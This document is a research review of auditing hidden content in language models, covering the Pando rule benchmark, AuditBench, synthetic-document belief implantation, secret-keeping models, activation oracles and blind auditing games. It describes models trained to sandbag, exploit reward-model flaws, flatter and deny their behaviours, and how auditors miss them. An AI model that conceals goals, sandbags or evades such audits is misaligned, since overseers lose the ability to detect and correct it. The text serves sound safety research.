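That information could come from the model's own explanation instead of a white-box tool. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here D is the set of example answers, V is the model's explanation, W is the tool's output, X is a new case and Y is the model's answer to it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the listed evidence. The term I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

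The proof uses the fact that if the chance of a yes is p given the evidence, the best guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A tool therefore can't raise accuracy by more than it shifts p on average. Pinsker's inequality limits that average shift based on how much information the tool supplies. If a tool supplies 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the limit is √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already determines the answer, the limit is zero.

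The bound works in only one direction, because new information may not change any guesses. If the examples make a yes 70% likely and a tool refines this to 60% in some cases and 80% in others, the best guess is still yes every time. The bound also assumes a perfect predictor. GPT-5.1 may fail to use something in the ten examples and do better once a tool highlights it, even if the tool adds no information.

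### What the tools added

Relevance patching was the most useful white-box tool. Like ordinary gradient-based attribution, it works backwards from the output to score each part of the input, but it replaces the gradients with rules for dividing the output's score among the parts that produced it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) compared both methods with the effects of changing activations directly. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with those effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution and 0.956 for relevance patching.

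Zhong and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which shows what words an intermediate layer's activations would produce if they came from the final layer. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how features influence one another as the model produces its answer. The researchers got the model's explanation by starting its response with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

The table gives percentages. The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy are about two points either way.

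| Evidence besides the ten answers | Accuracy: no explanation | Accuracy: faithful | Accuracy: unfaithful | Right fields (F1): no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
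| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself faithfully, but slightly reduced accuracy when it didn't. Relevance patching helped in all three conditions. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and circuit tracing never improved accuracy by more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes reduced it.

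Relevance patching helped much more with naming the fields than with predicting answers. The gap is widest for complex rules, as these results from models without explanations show:

| Depth | Bits to specify fields and leaves | Accuracy: ten answers alone | Accuracy: with relevance patching | F1: ten answers alone | F1: with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
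| 2 | 8.1 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 |

An analyst who knows all four fields in a depth-4 tree must still work out the outcome at each of the 16 leaves, and ten random cases typically reach only seven or eight of them. Whether the analyst identified the fields is therefore a fairer measure of what the tool revealed.

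The accuracy gains look less impressive next to a baseline with no access to the models' internals. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers, and takes a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with unfaithful ones, nearly as much as relevance patching. The program had an advantage because its design used the fact that the rule was a shallow tree. Still, its success means that GPT-5.1 could have inferred more from the examples, so part of a tool's apparent gain could come from making up for GPT-5.1's weak reasoning. At naming the fields, the program scored only 68.0% on models without explanations, well below relevance patching. This gap is better evidence that relevance patching extracted information from inside the models.

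### Why gradients helped

To find out what the tools were detecting, Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output to calculate a score for each of the five fields with two values, across 80 car-buying models. They then examined what explained the variation in the scores.

For relevance patching, 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the field was in the hidden rule, and only 3% on which field it was. For example, the car's brand had an average score of 10.2 in models whose rule used it and 3.0 in the others. Ordinary gradients showed the same pattern less strongly, with 19% of the variation depending on whether the field was in the rule.

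The logit lens showed the reverse pattern. The choice of field explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that field explained about 2% more. Brand averaged −9.5 when the rule used it and −9.9 when it didn't, a much smaller difference than the gap between brand and other fields. An analyst reading these scores would learn that the model was processing information about cars, which is already obvious from the prompt.

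Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem. In a model that approved only used cars, some active features had labels about a vehicle's condition, but others had labels about BMWs and vehicle safety. A feature can be active because the text mentions a car's condition, whether or not the decision depends on it. Across all ten fields, scores based on these labels were no better than chance at identifying which fields the rule used.

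This explains the results well, but it doesn't show that the autoencoders' features contain no trace of the rule. The researchers scored a field by how often feature labels mentioned it, so they would miss a relevant feature with a poor label. The autoencoders were also trained on the original Gemma, not on the fine-tuned copies. The benchmark suits gradients unusually well because every field has its own words in the prompt, and adding up the scores of those words gives a score for the field. This wouldn't work for a rule about something less explicit, such as whether a request sounds evasive.

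### An automated search for something better

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about 25 hours and $600 of computing credits to improve the analyst. Claude Code tried 78 versions, starting from one that combined ordinary gradients with the model's explanations. On car-buying models, the final version predicted 82.7% of answers, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. On the other two decisions, it predicted 80.6%, compared with 79.2%. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, though the improvement in naming fields was somewhat larger.

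The agent adopted relevance patching within minutes. Most of its later improvements helped GPT-5.1 reason about the evidence, for instance by listing simple rules that fit the examples and telling it to check its answer against all ten. More than 45 other attempts failed, including several with sparse autoencoders, attention weights and probes.

Better evidence may not be enough, as one of the final version's mistakes shows. The hidden rule used a car's colour, horsepower and drivetrain, which had the three highest attribution scores. But GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used only colour and drivetrain, which was right 75% of the time. GPT-5.1 had been instructed to start with one or two fields and add more only if necessary.

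The search is modest evidence that there are few easy improvements under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about tools that would need new training or a different choice of cases, because the agent had to work with the same ten inputs.

### A re-test with less damaged models

In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace questioned whether Pando's models are healthy enough to represent ordinary ones. They examined 80 of the car-buying models that had learned only to say yes or no. The quality of these models' ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original Gemma's. A language model judge could distinguish their reasoning on maths problems from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

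Wang and colleagues then planted the same 80 rules by a different method, training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The new models followed their rules at least 95% of the time, the same standard as before, but conversed better and reasoned much more like the original model. The logit lens's accuracy tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in four measures of the models' condition accounted for 25% of the variation in the change in the lens's accuracy, beyond the effect of depth.

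The logit lens's poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to how Zhong and colleagues trained the models. The finding is only a correlation, though, and a tool can improve on some models without beating the ten answers alone. *The Model Organism Lottery (2026)* also found that the training method strongly affects how easily tools can read planted behaviours, and that these effects mostly don't carry over from one tool or type of model to another.

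The re-test also showed that some rules depend on fewer fields than their depth, although Zhong and colleagues say the two numbers are always equal. The trees' leaves are random, so a question may have no effect on the answer. For example, if a tree gives the same answers for leather and cloth seats in every branch, the seats don't matter. Of the rules that Wang and colleagues checked, 10 of the 20 at depth 2 and 2 of the 20 at depth 3 were equivalent to a rule about one field. The F1 scores already allow for this because they count only fields that can change the model's answer. The results by depth don't, so they make deeper rules look easier than they are.

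Simpler rules were both easier to guess and less damaging to train in. As a result, tools recovered rules better from the original models with greater general ability, which nearly led to the false conclusion that greater ability makes a model's rule easier to recover. The same correlation appeared for an analyst who saw only the ten answers, so a model's conversational ability couldn't explain it. The correlation disappeared once Wang and colleagues accounted for the simplicity of the rules.

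Pando also reports five runs of the relevance-patching analyst on the same depth-3 model. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and the analyst proposed a different rule almost every time. Pando's averages cover 240 models per condition, which smooths out much of this noise, but one success or failure on a single model means very little.

### What an easier or harder test would change

Zhong and colleagues argue that Pando is a favourable setting, so tools that fail on it are unlikely to succeed at real audits. Their argument is reasonable for the size and form of the rules, because the rules are short, the fields have names, and the researchers confirmed that every model had learned its rule.

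In another respect the test is harder than a real audit, because the analyst can't choose the cases. An auditor who suspected that price mattered could change only the price and see whether the answer flipped. A few dozen well-chosen cases would probably be enough to identify most depth-3 rules without any white-box tool. Relevance patching's lead also shrank from about 10 points when the analyst had three examples to less than 5 with ten. Pando therefore mainly measures the value of internal access when the analyst has few queries.

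All of the models are small copies of one original, and all of the rules are decision trees. Testing another kind of rule, such as weighted sums or rules about the tone of a message, would show whether gradients help more generally. Anyone extending the benchmark should also draw new rules. Zhong and colleagues published the hidden rule alongside each model, which makes their results easy to check, but a future analyst model could have seen the answers in its training data.

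### Asking models about random preferences

A different test with random rules suggests that asking can work even if nobody has taught the model to explain itself. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each faced a different kind of choice. One character might choose between flats that differ in five features, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight from −100 to +100, so a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character, without showing it the weights.

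The researchers then asked the model how much each feature mattered, in a separate conversation from any choices. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that its choices revealed. The original GPT-4o's answers correlated at only 0.10 with those weights, so common sense can't account for the result. After the model was trained further on correct reports about half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

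In Pando, by contrast, explanations from models that had learned only to say yes or no raised accuracy by just 1.4 points. GPT-4o is much more capable, and Plunkett and colleagues asked it directly for the weights instead of letting it finish a sentence. The black-box confounder may therefore be a bigger problem with capable models, since a model trained without explanations may still be able to give them.

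### When nobody planted the rule

Without a planted rule, an analyst can check a proposed rule only against the model's outputs. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for compact rules in models fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. Their method translates activations into words and combines a few of them into a rule. Rules built from 16 words reproduced an average of 88.8% of the models' decisions on six yes-or-no tasks.

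But when Gao and colleagues kept the same words and fitted the rules to the correct labels instead of the models' decisions, agreement with the models was almost unchanged, at 88.7%. The models were mostly right, so a rule that describes the task also predicts most of their decisions. The informative cases are the 281 where a model made a mistake. The original rules reproduced 66% of these mistakes and the refitted ones 64%, compared with 51% for rules based on the words in the text. The activations seem to carry some information about the models' own errors, but high overall agreement is weak evidence that a rule describes how a particular model decides. When the planted rule is random, knowing what a sensible model would do doesn't help the analyst predict the model's decisions.

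## Hidden facts, words and behaviours trained into language models

The rules in *Pando* only decide between yes and no. Researchers have also trained secret words, false facts and bad habits into language models, then tested whether an analyst can discover them. They often train the model not to reveal this content, since otherwise the analyst could just ask.

### Two ways to implant content

One way to train hidden content into a model is to use conversations that show the content without stating it, so that the model learns by imitation. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this for *AuditBench*, a collection of models for testing auditing tools. They instructed a version of Claude to behave in a certain way, such as always flattering the user, and recorded 3,000 conversations with it. They then fine-tuned another model on these conversations and on 3,000 ordinary ones that kept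 its behaviour normal in other respects.

The other way, synthetic document fine-tuning, states the content outright. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences.
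2. A language model planned and wrote varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, then revised them.
3. They mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker in front of each synthetic one. Without these precautions, the model brought up the fact in unrelated conversations.
4. They fine-tuned the model to predict the text, as in its original training.

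Habits can be trained in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 showed some behaviour. A model trained on these documents showed the same behaviour when told it was PRISM-4.

### Checking that the content took hold

A model might repeat that cakes bake at 450°F without using this in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave their models tasks that depend on the fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the models, for example by telling them they had just been fine-tuned on something false, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns.

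The experiments covered 24 facts, from plausible to absurd. Editing the model's weights directly mostly failed. Putting the fact in the prompt worked on indirect tasks, but the models often abandoned it when challenged. Training on synthetic documents worked both on indirect tasks and under challenge, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so whether the model appears to hold the law depends on the test.

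*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same effect with fewer resources by training a model to accept any facts listed in its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but under repeated push-back the model still abandoned these facts more readily than models abandoned facts implanted with documents.

Experimenters also need to know whether an implanted fact looks like ordinary knowledge inside the model. If it doesn't, a tool might find it only because it is artificial. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, trained probes to tell true from false, and tested the probes on topics left out of their training. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training cutoff. Plausible facts are therefore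 the fairest ones to plant. The probes may have relied partly on style, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### Secret words, encoded instructions and the user's gender

White-box tests of secrets rely on the idea that a model must represent a secret to act on it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to hint at the word "smile" without ever writing it. The logit lens gave "smile" a high probability around layers 30 to 37.

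Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) extended this to three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One group of models hinted at a secret word that never appeared in their training data. Another model followed instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, without revealing what they were. Each model in a third group treated every user as a woman, or every user as a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave each one a task that required its secret. For example, they asked the first group for hints about a word of their choice and checked that the hints fitted the secret word.

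The analyst was a small language model that was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the model trained to keep the secret, and usually the output of one tool. In ordinary exchanges, the secret-keeping model's behaviour could reveal the secret. Words from the logit lens or sparse autoencoders improved the analyst's guesses in most of these cases. The same tools barely helped when applied to the original models, so the useful signal came from the planted content.

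The results were different when the user demanded the secret and the model refused. Prefilling, a black-box technique, was then the most effective. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In a variant, they had the model write the user's next message, because training had taught it to keep the secret only when answering as the assistant. These techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. White-box tools also helped with both, but less.

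None of the tools did well at extracting secret words when the model refused to reveal them. A model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may contain little information about it. Prefilling worked poorly because training had strongly suppressed one English word. It worked noticeably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

White-box tools looked unrealistically good on secret words in an earlier draft because the researchers had trained those models only on the secret, which left traces of it throughout their activations. For the final version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

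### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour in some models through conversations and in others through documents, then trained the models not to admit to it. The milder form of this training used answers edited to remove any admission, and the stronger form also penalized the unedited answers. The 14 behaviours, two implanting methods and two forms of training produced 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

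According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, document-trained models admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage, and conversation-trained models did so on about 9%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The analyst was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched. These are some of the average success rates over all the models:

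| Extra tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

Ten guesses leave more room for lucky matches than one, but every tool had the same ten, so the comparison between tools is fair.

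A model's training affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with document-trained models that had received the milder secrecy training, and on 22.2% with conversation-trained models that had received the stronger training. With the latter models, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, made almost no difference with conversation-trained models that had received the milder training, and slightly reduced success with models that had received the stronger training.

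Hidden behaviours are probably easier to find in document-trained models because the training data described the behaviour in words. When such a model continues raw text, it can produce something like those documents, and this technique found the behaviour more than 80% of the time. It is a fair way to detect a hidden behaviour, but it is closer to recovering a text than to working out what a model has learned.

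Model diffing had a similar weakness. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a method that keeps only the strongest direction in the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original model's. The method did much better than earlier ones on AuditBench's document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on its conversation-trained models.

### Why good tools didn't always help

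Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by running it on fixed prompts and having another model judge whether the output pointed to the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem was that the agent didn't use its tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did. False evidence also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviours they didn't have, and the agent spent its time following up these admissions.

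The agent sometimes missed the right hypothesis even when it had good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder found active features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. When the agent did make the connection, a tool could help a lot. With one document-trained model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 by prefilling with generated prompts, so even here it didn't need access to the model's internals.

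Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best agents, which might use the same tools better. The tests without an agent are less affected by this, but they are biased in another way, because a judge who already knows the behaviour can more easily recognize evidence for it.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are meant to save the analyst from interpreting lists of words and features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it would study. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholders and a question, such as what the secret word is. At an early layer, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

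h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added part the same length as h, so only the direction of v matters. The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. The tasks included reporting what instructions a chatbot had received and predicting the words just before or after those that produced the activations. None of the training activations came from fine-tuned models, so tests with planted secrets show whether the skill carries over to such models.

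On Cywiński and colleagues' models, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on invented people with random tastes, the kind of test that an earlier tool, LIT, had failed. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The way the facts were trained into the models may explain some of the failures. The fine-tuned open models recalled more than 80% of the facts when asked open questions, but were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

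Scores also depend heavily on what the model under study is doing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that an oracle recovered 93% of secret words from models that were giving hints. The 21% score came from prompts that demanded the secret, given to a different model trained with far more unrelated conversation.

An oracle can also have more information than its answer shows. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found that an oracle for Gemma 2 identified the secret word 22% of the time when writing freely but 59% of the time when it had to score 20 candidate words. Across their oracles, most wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" and "password" rather than other candidates.

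Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles can be worse at finding a model's secret word when they are trained on activations from a model that already has that secret. In the clearest case, the success rate fell from 94% for an ordinary oracle to 35%, while oracles trained on models with other secrets got 71%. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. Probes could still read the missing word from the oracle's own activations, so the failure was in reporting it.

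A likely explanation is that the secret was present in nearly all the training activations, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The same problem could arise outside planted tests, because researchers studying a frontier model would normally train the oracle on that model's own activations, and the oracle might then miss whatever is always present in them. So far the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and five secret words, and the effect was smaller for models trained to refuse more strictly.

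### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which limits what it learns to report. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for such questions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They reward a pair of models for accurately rebuilding activations from written descriptions. After training, the rebuilt activations explained between 60% and 80% of the variance in the originals.

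The reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from an earlier auditing game. These agents found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the model's training data.

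In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested for knowledge that nobody had planted but that could be checked against recorded answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age group of bloggers and the historical period of prose. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text.

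This test is closer to the aim of microscope AI than finding a secret word is, because Qwen had picked up something it couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a model better at this wouldn't have needed the activations. Researchers who want to run the test on a frontier model will have to find attributes that the model can't report.

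Bazzani and Mossing also tracked their scores during training. Recovery of secret words improved for most of the run, but scores for historical period and for describing how Qwen solved maths problems peaked early and then fell. Details that are useful to an analyst may contribute little to rebuilding an activation. A developer who used secret words to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with a tool that is worse at other kinds of extraction. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, but rewarding them only in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate with few drawbacks.

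### Single items and theories

Researchers in these studies mostly planted a single word, false fact or habit that they wrote themselves. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they implanted isolated facts, not large systems of connected beliefs. A theory of a domain consists of many claims that depend on one another, so an analyst has to recover the connections as well as the claims.

An analyst with a 60% chance of getting any one claim right would recover all of a ten-claim theory only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰) if the chances were independent. Real errors would be correlated, and part of a theory can still be useful. A bigger difficulty is that several of these tests give credit for finding the right topic. If an activation oracle outputs "gravity" and "distance", an investigator has a good lead but can't derive the inverse-square law from those two words.

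Synthetic documents also state their content in words, whereas nobody writes down in advance what a model learns from raw measurements of planets or patients. Models trained on conversations are a little closer to the second case, because they learn a habit from examples. White-box tools helped less on these than on the other AuditBench models.

Researchers could get closer to testing a theory with existing methods. They could write training documents about an invented science with dozens of linked claims, leaving out some conclusions that follow from the rest. Questions like Slocum and colleagues' bakery estimates would show whether the model uses the missing conclusions, and the analyst's score would depend on finding them.

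## Keeping the analyst blind: contests and auditing games

Most of the analysts described so far, apart from the AI agents in *Pando* and AuditBench, knew what they were looking for. An analyst who knows the answer can try five tools on each of a model's forty layers and report whichever of the 200 results shows it. Even when done in good faith, this doesn't show that anyone could have found the answer without already knowing it.

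Choosing the problem has a similar effect. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains that researchers often demonstrate their methods on models and tasks picked to suit those methods. In a blind test, someone else picks the model and withholds the answer from the analyst.

### Running a blind test

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during testing. A red team of three or four people trained five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

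The first step is to separate the people who build the models from those who analyse them. Taylor and colleagues appointed a referee to enforce the rules and played a practice game to look for gaps in the barrier between the teams. The analysts, called the blue team, weren't allowed to work out which public model each of the five models came from, because comparing a model's scores with those of its original could have revealed the answer. They also had to report anything they learned by accident.

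Information can leak through the files too. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave a blue team pairs of models, one ordinary and one altered. In a round about medical misinformation, only the altered model's files contained LoRA modules, small sets of extra weights added during fine-tuning, so the blue team could tell the models apart without questioning either one. It still failed to work out the hidden behaviour, even with hints.

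Next, the builders confirm that the models learned the planted content, write down the answer and seal it. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* did this with a cryptographic commitment, which lets outsiders check that nobody changed the answer later. One way to make a commitment is with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reverse. The organisers publish the fingerprint before the contest and the answer afterwards, so anyone can hash the answer and compare the two fingerprints. If the answer is short, the organisers should add random text before hashing it, because otherwise a solver could hash likely answers until one matched.

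The organisers then fix what the analysts may use and for how long. In the first phase of the final sandbagging game, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations but not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 example answers.

Analysts have to commit to their claims before anyone reveals the answer. Taylor and colleagues asked the blue team for the probability that each model was sandbagging, both overall and on each test. To win, the team had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every harmless one at most 50%. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

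Some of the models should contain nothing to find, because otherwise an analyst who always reports a problem will always be right. Three of the five models in the final game were harmless. The red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, so strange behaviour alone wasn't evidence of sandbagging.

### Two networks with secret rules

Casper posted two challenges in February 2023, each with a network he had trained on labels from a secret rule. Solvers had to recover the rule and explain how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, mostly in about 24 working hours each.

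The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups, labeled 0 and 1. Casper had picked one image, a handwritten 1, and measured how much every other image differed from it, pixel by pixel. Very similar and very different images got the label 1, and those in between got 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found one group of neurons that responded to images like the chosen one and another that responded to images like its negative. The network output 1 if either group was active enough. When they switched off the first group, the network's accuracy fell to chance on images resembling the chosen one and barely changed on images resembling the negative. When they switched off the second group instead, accuracy fell to chance only on images resembling the negative.

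This was a full solution, but the test had a flaw. Casper had published the chosen image as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule by experimenting with the model, without examining its internals. Casper regrets giving the hint but is confident the winners would have succeeded without it.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and output 0 or 1. The rule for the correct output was deliberately awkward. For example, one step tested whether x² was less than 200√y, and another used the remainder when the whole-number part of x^1.5 was divided by 8. Casper trained the network on half of all possible pairs, and it classified about 97% of the other half correctly.

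Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the network had never learned this rule. As they described it, the network had memorized four scores for each number, a, b, c and d, and answered 1 when two conditions held:

a(x) + b(y) > s  and  c(x) + d(y) > t

Here s and t are fixed thresholds. They tested this by swapping activations between inputs in every way the explanation allowed. The network still got 94% of pairs right, compared with 98.6% normally. The explanation therefore covers most of what the network does, but an analyst cannot work out from a list of memorized scores that the original rule involved x² and 200√y.

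Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". The solvers didn't see the missing rule as a failure, since they had explained the network and doubted that the rule would help predict its behaviour. Casper agreed that this wasn't a loss for interpretability in general, but thought it weakened the case for microscope AI. Even an excellent understanding of a network may not provide useful knowledge about its subject.

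Both positions are reasonable, because the solvers recovered the mechanism and nobody could have recovered a rule that the network didn't contain. The network's accuracy on held-out pairs didn't prove that it had learned the rule, because most of those pairs had neighbours in the training data and the network could interpolate between them. A better check is to leave a whole region out of the training data, much as Li and colleagues left out every Othello game that began with C5. Casper also decided how to count the solution after reading it. That was fair for a prize, but a stricter test would have set separate scores for the rule and the mechanism in advance.

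### Finding triggers in an image classifier

A later contest, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), had a clearer answer key. It used an image classifier with implanted trojans, flaws that make a network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a particular trigger. A smiley emoji on any photo usually made the network label the photo a bullfrog. Other triggers were textures, such as elephant skin, or ordinary objects, such as a fork.

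Entrants had to produce pictures or captions that would help people identify 12 of these triggers. The organisers showed each entry to 100 people, who chose every trigger from eight options. The best method in an earlier study had a success rate of 49%, and guessing would give 12.5%. If people recognized a share k of the triggers and guessed the rest at random, then

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

so they recognized only about 42%. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four entries, and the winner beat the 49% record. It trained an image generator to make patches that fool the classifier. Textures remained hard to identify with any method.

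The 100 people didn't know the triggers, but the entrants did, because the earlier study had published them. Entrants could therefore have adjusted their methods until the pictures looked right. A second challenge avoided this problem by using four secret triggers. Entrants knew which wrong answer each trigger caused and that all four triggers were ordinary objects. They could use any method but had only one guess per trigger.

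Five entries made 20 guesses in total, and 15 were right. Two entries identified all four triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Four of the five identified the chair, although it fooled the network only 17.6% of the time. These results are much better evidence than the multiple-choice scores, because nobody gave the entrants a list of options. However, both perfect entries compared the network with one that had no trojans. An analyst studying a model's ordinary knowledge would have no such network for comparison.

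### Auditing language models

In 2025, Samuel Marks and his colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Its training documents described 52 such flaws, and further training taught it to act on them and hide the objective. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and failed.

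It is hard to tell how much the sparse autoencoder contributed to these successes. The training documents described the flaws in words, so a team could find them by searching the text. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the autoencoder had also been trained on those documents. The successes are good evidence that a company could audit its own model this way, but weaker evidence that an analyst could recover the objective from the model alone.

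Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 and examined it with an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One feature was active when the model exploited many different flaws, for example by adding unnecessary decimals or recommending films. In Llama 3.3 itself, that feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers already knew the objective, and they acknowledge that the feature might not have helped a blind team. AI agents with natural language autoencoders later successfully audited the original model, not the Llama version, without its training data.

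The 2025 game had no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In the sandbagging game, false alarms were the main problem. After the first phase, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and the only model it was willing to deploy was one of the two sandbagging models.

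Probes for deception had pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to another model's harmless habit of using double negatives. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. In the second phase, the team trained the models on correct answers. Training on a single example greatly improved the scores of the sandbagging model the team had missed, so the team caught it. But the team also lowered its probability that the other sandbagging model was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, and finished with two of the five right.

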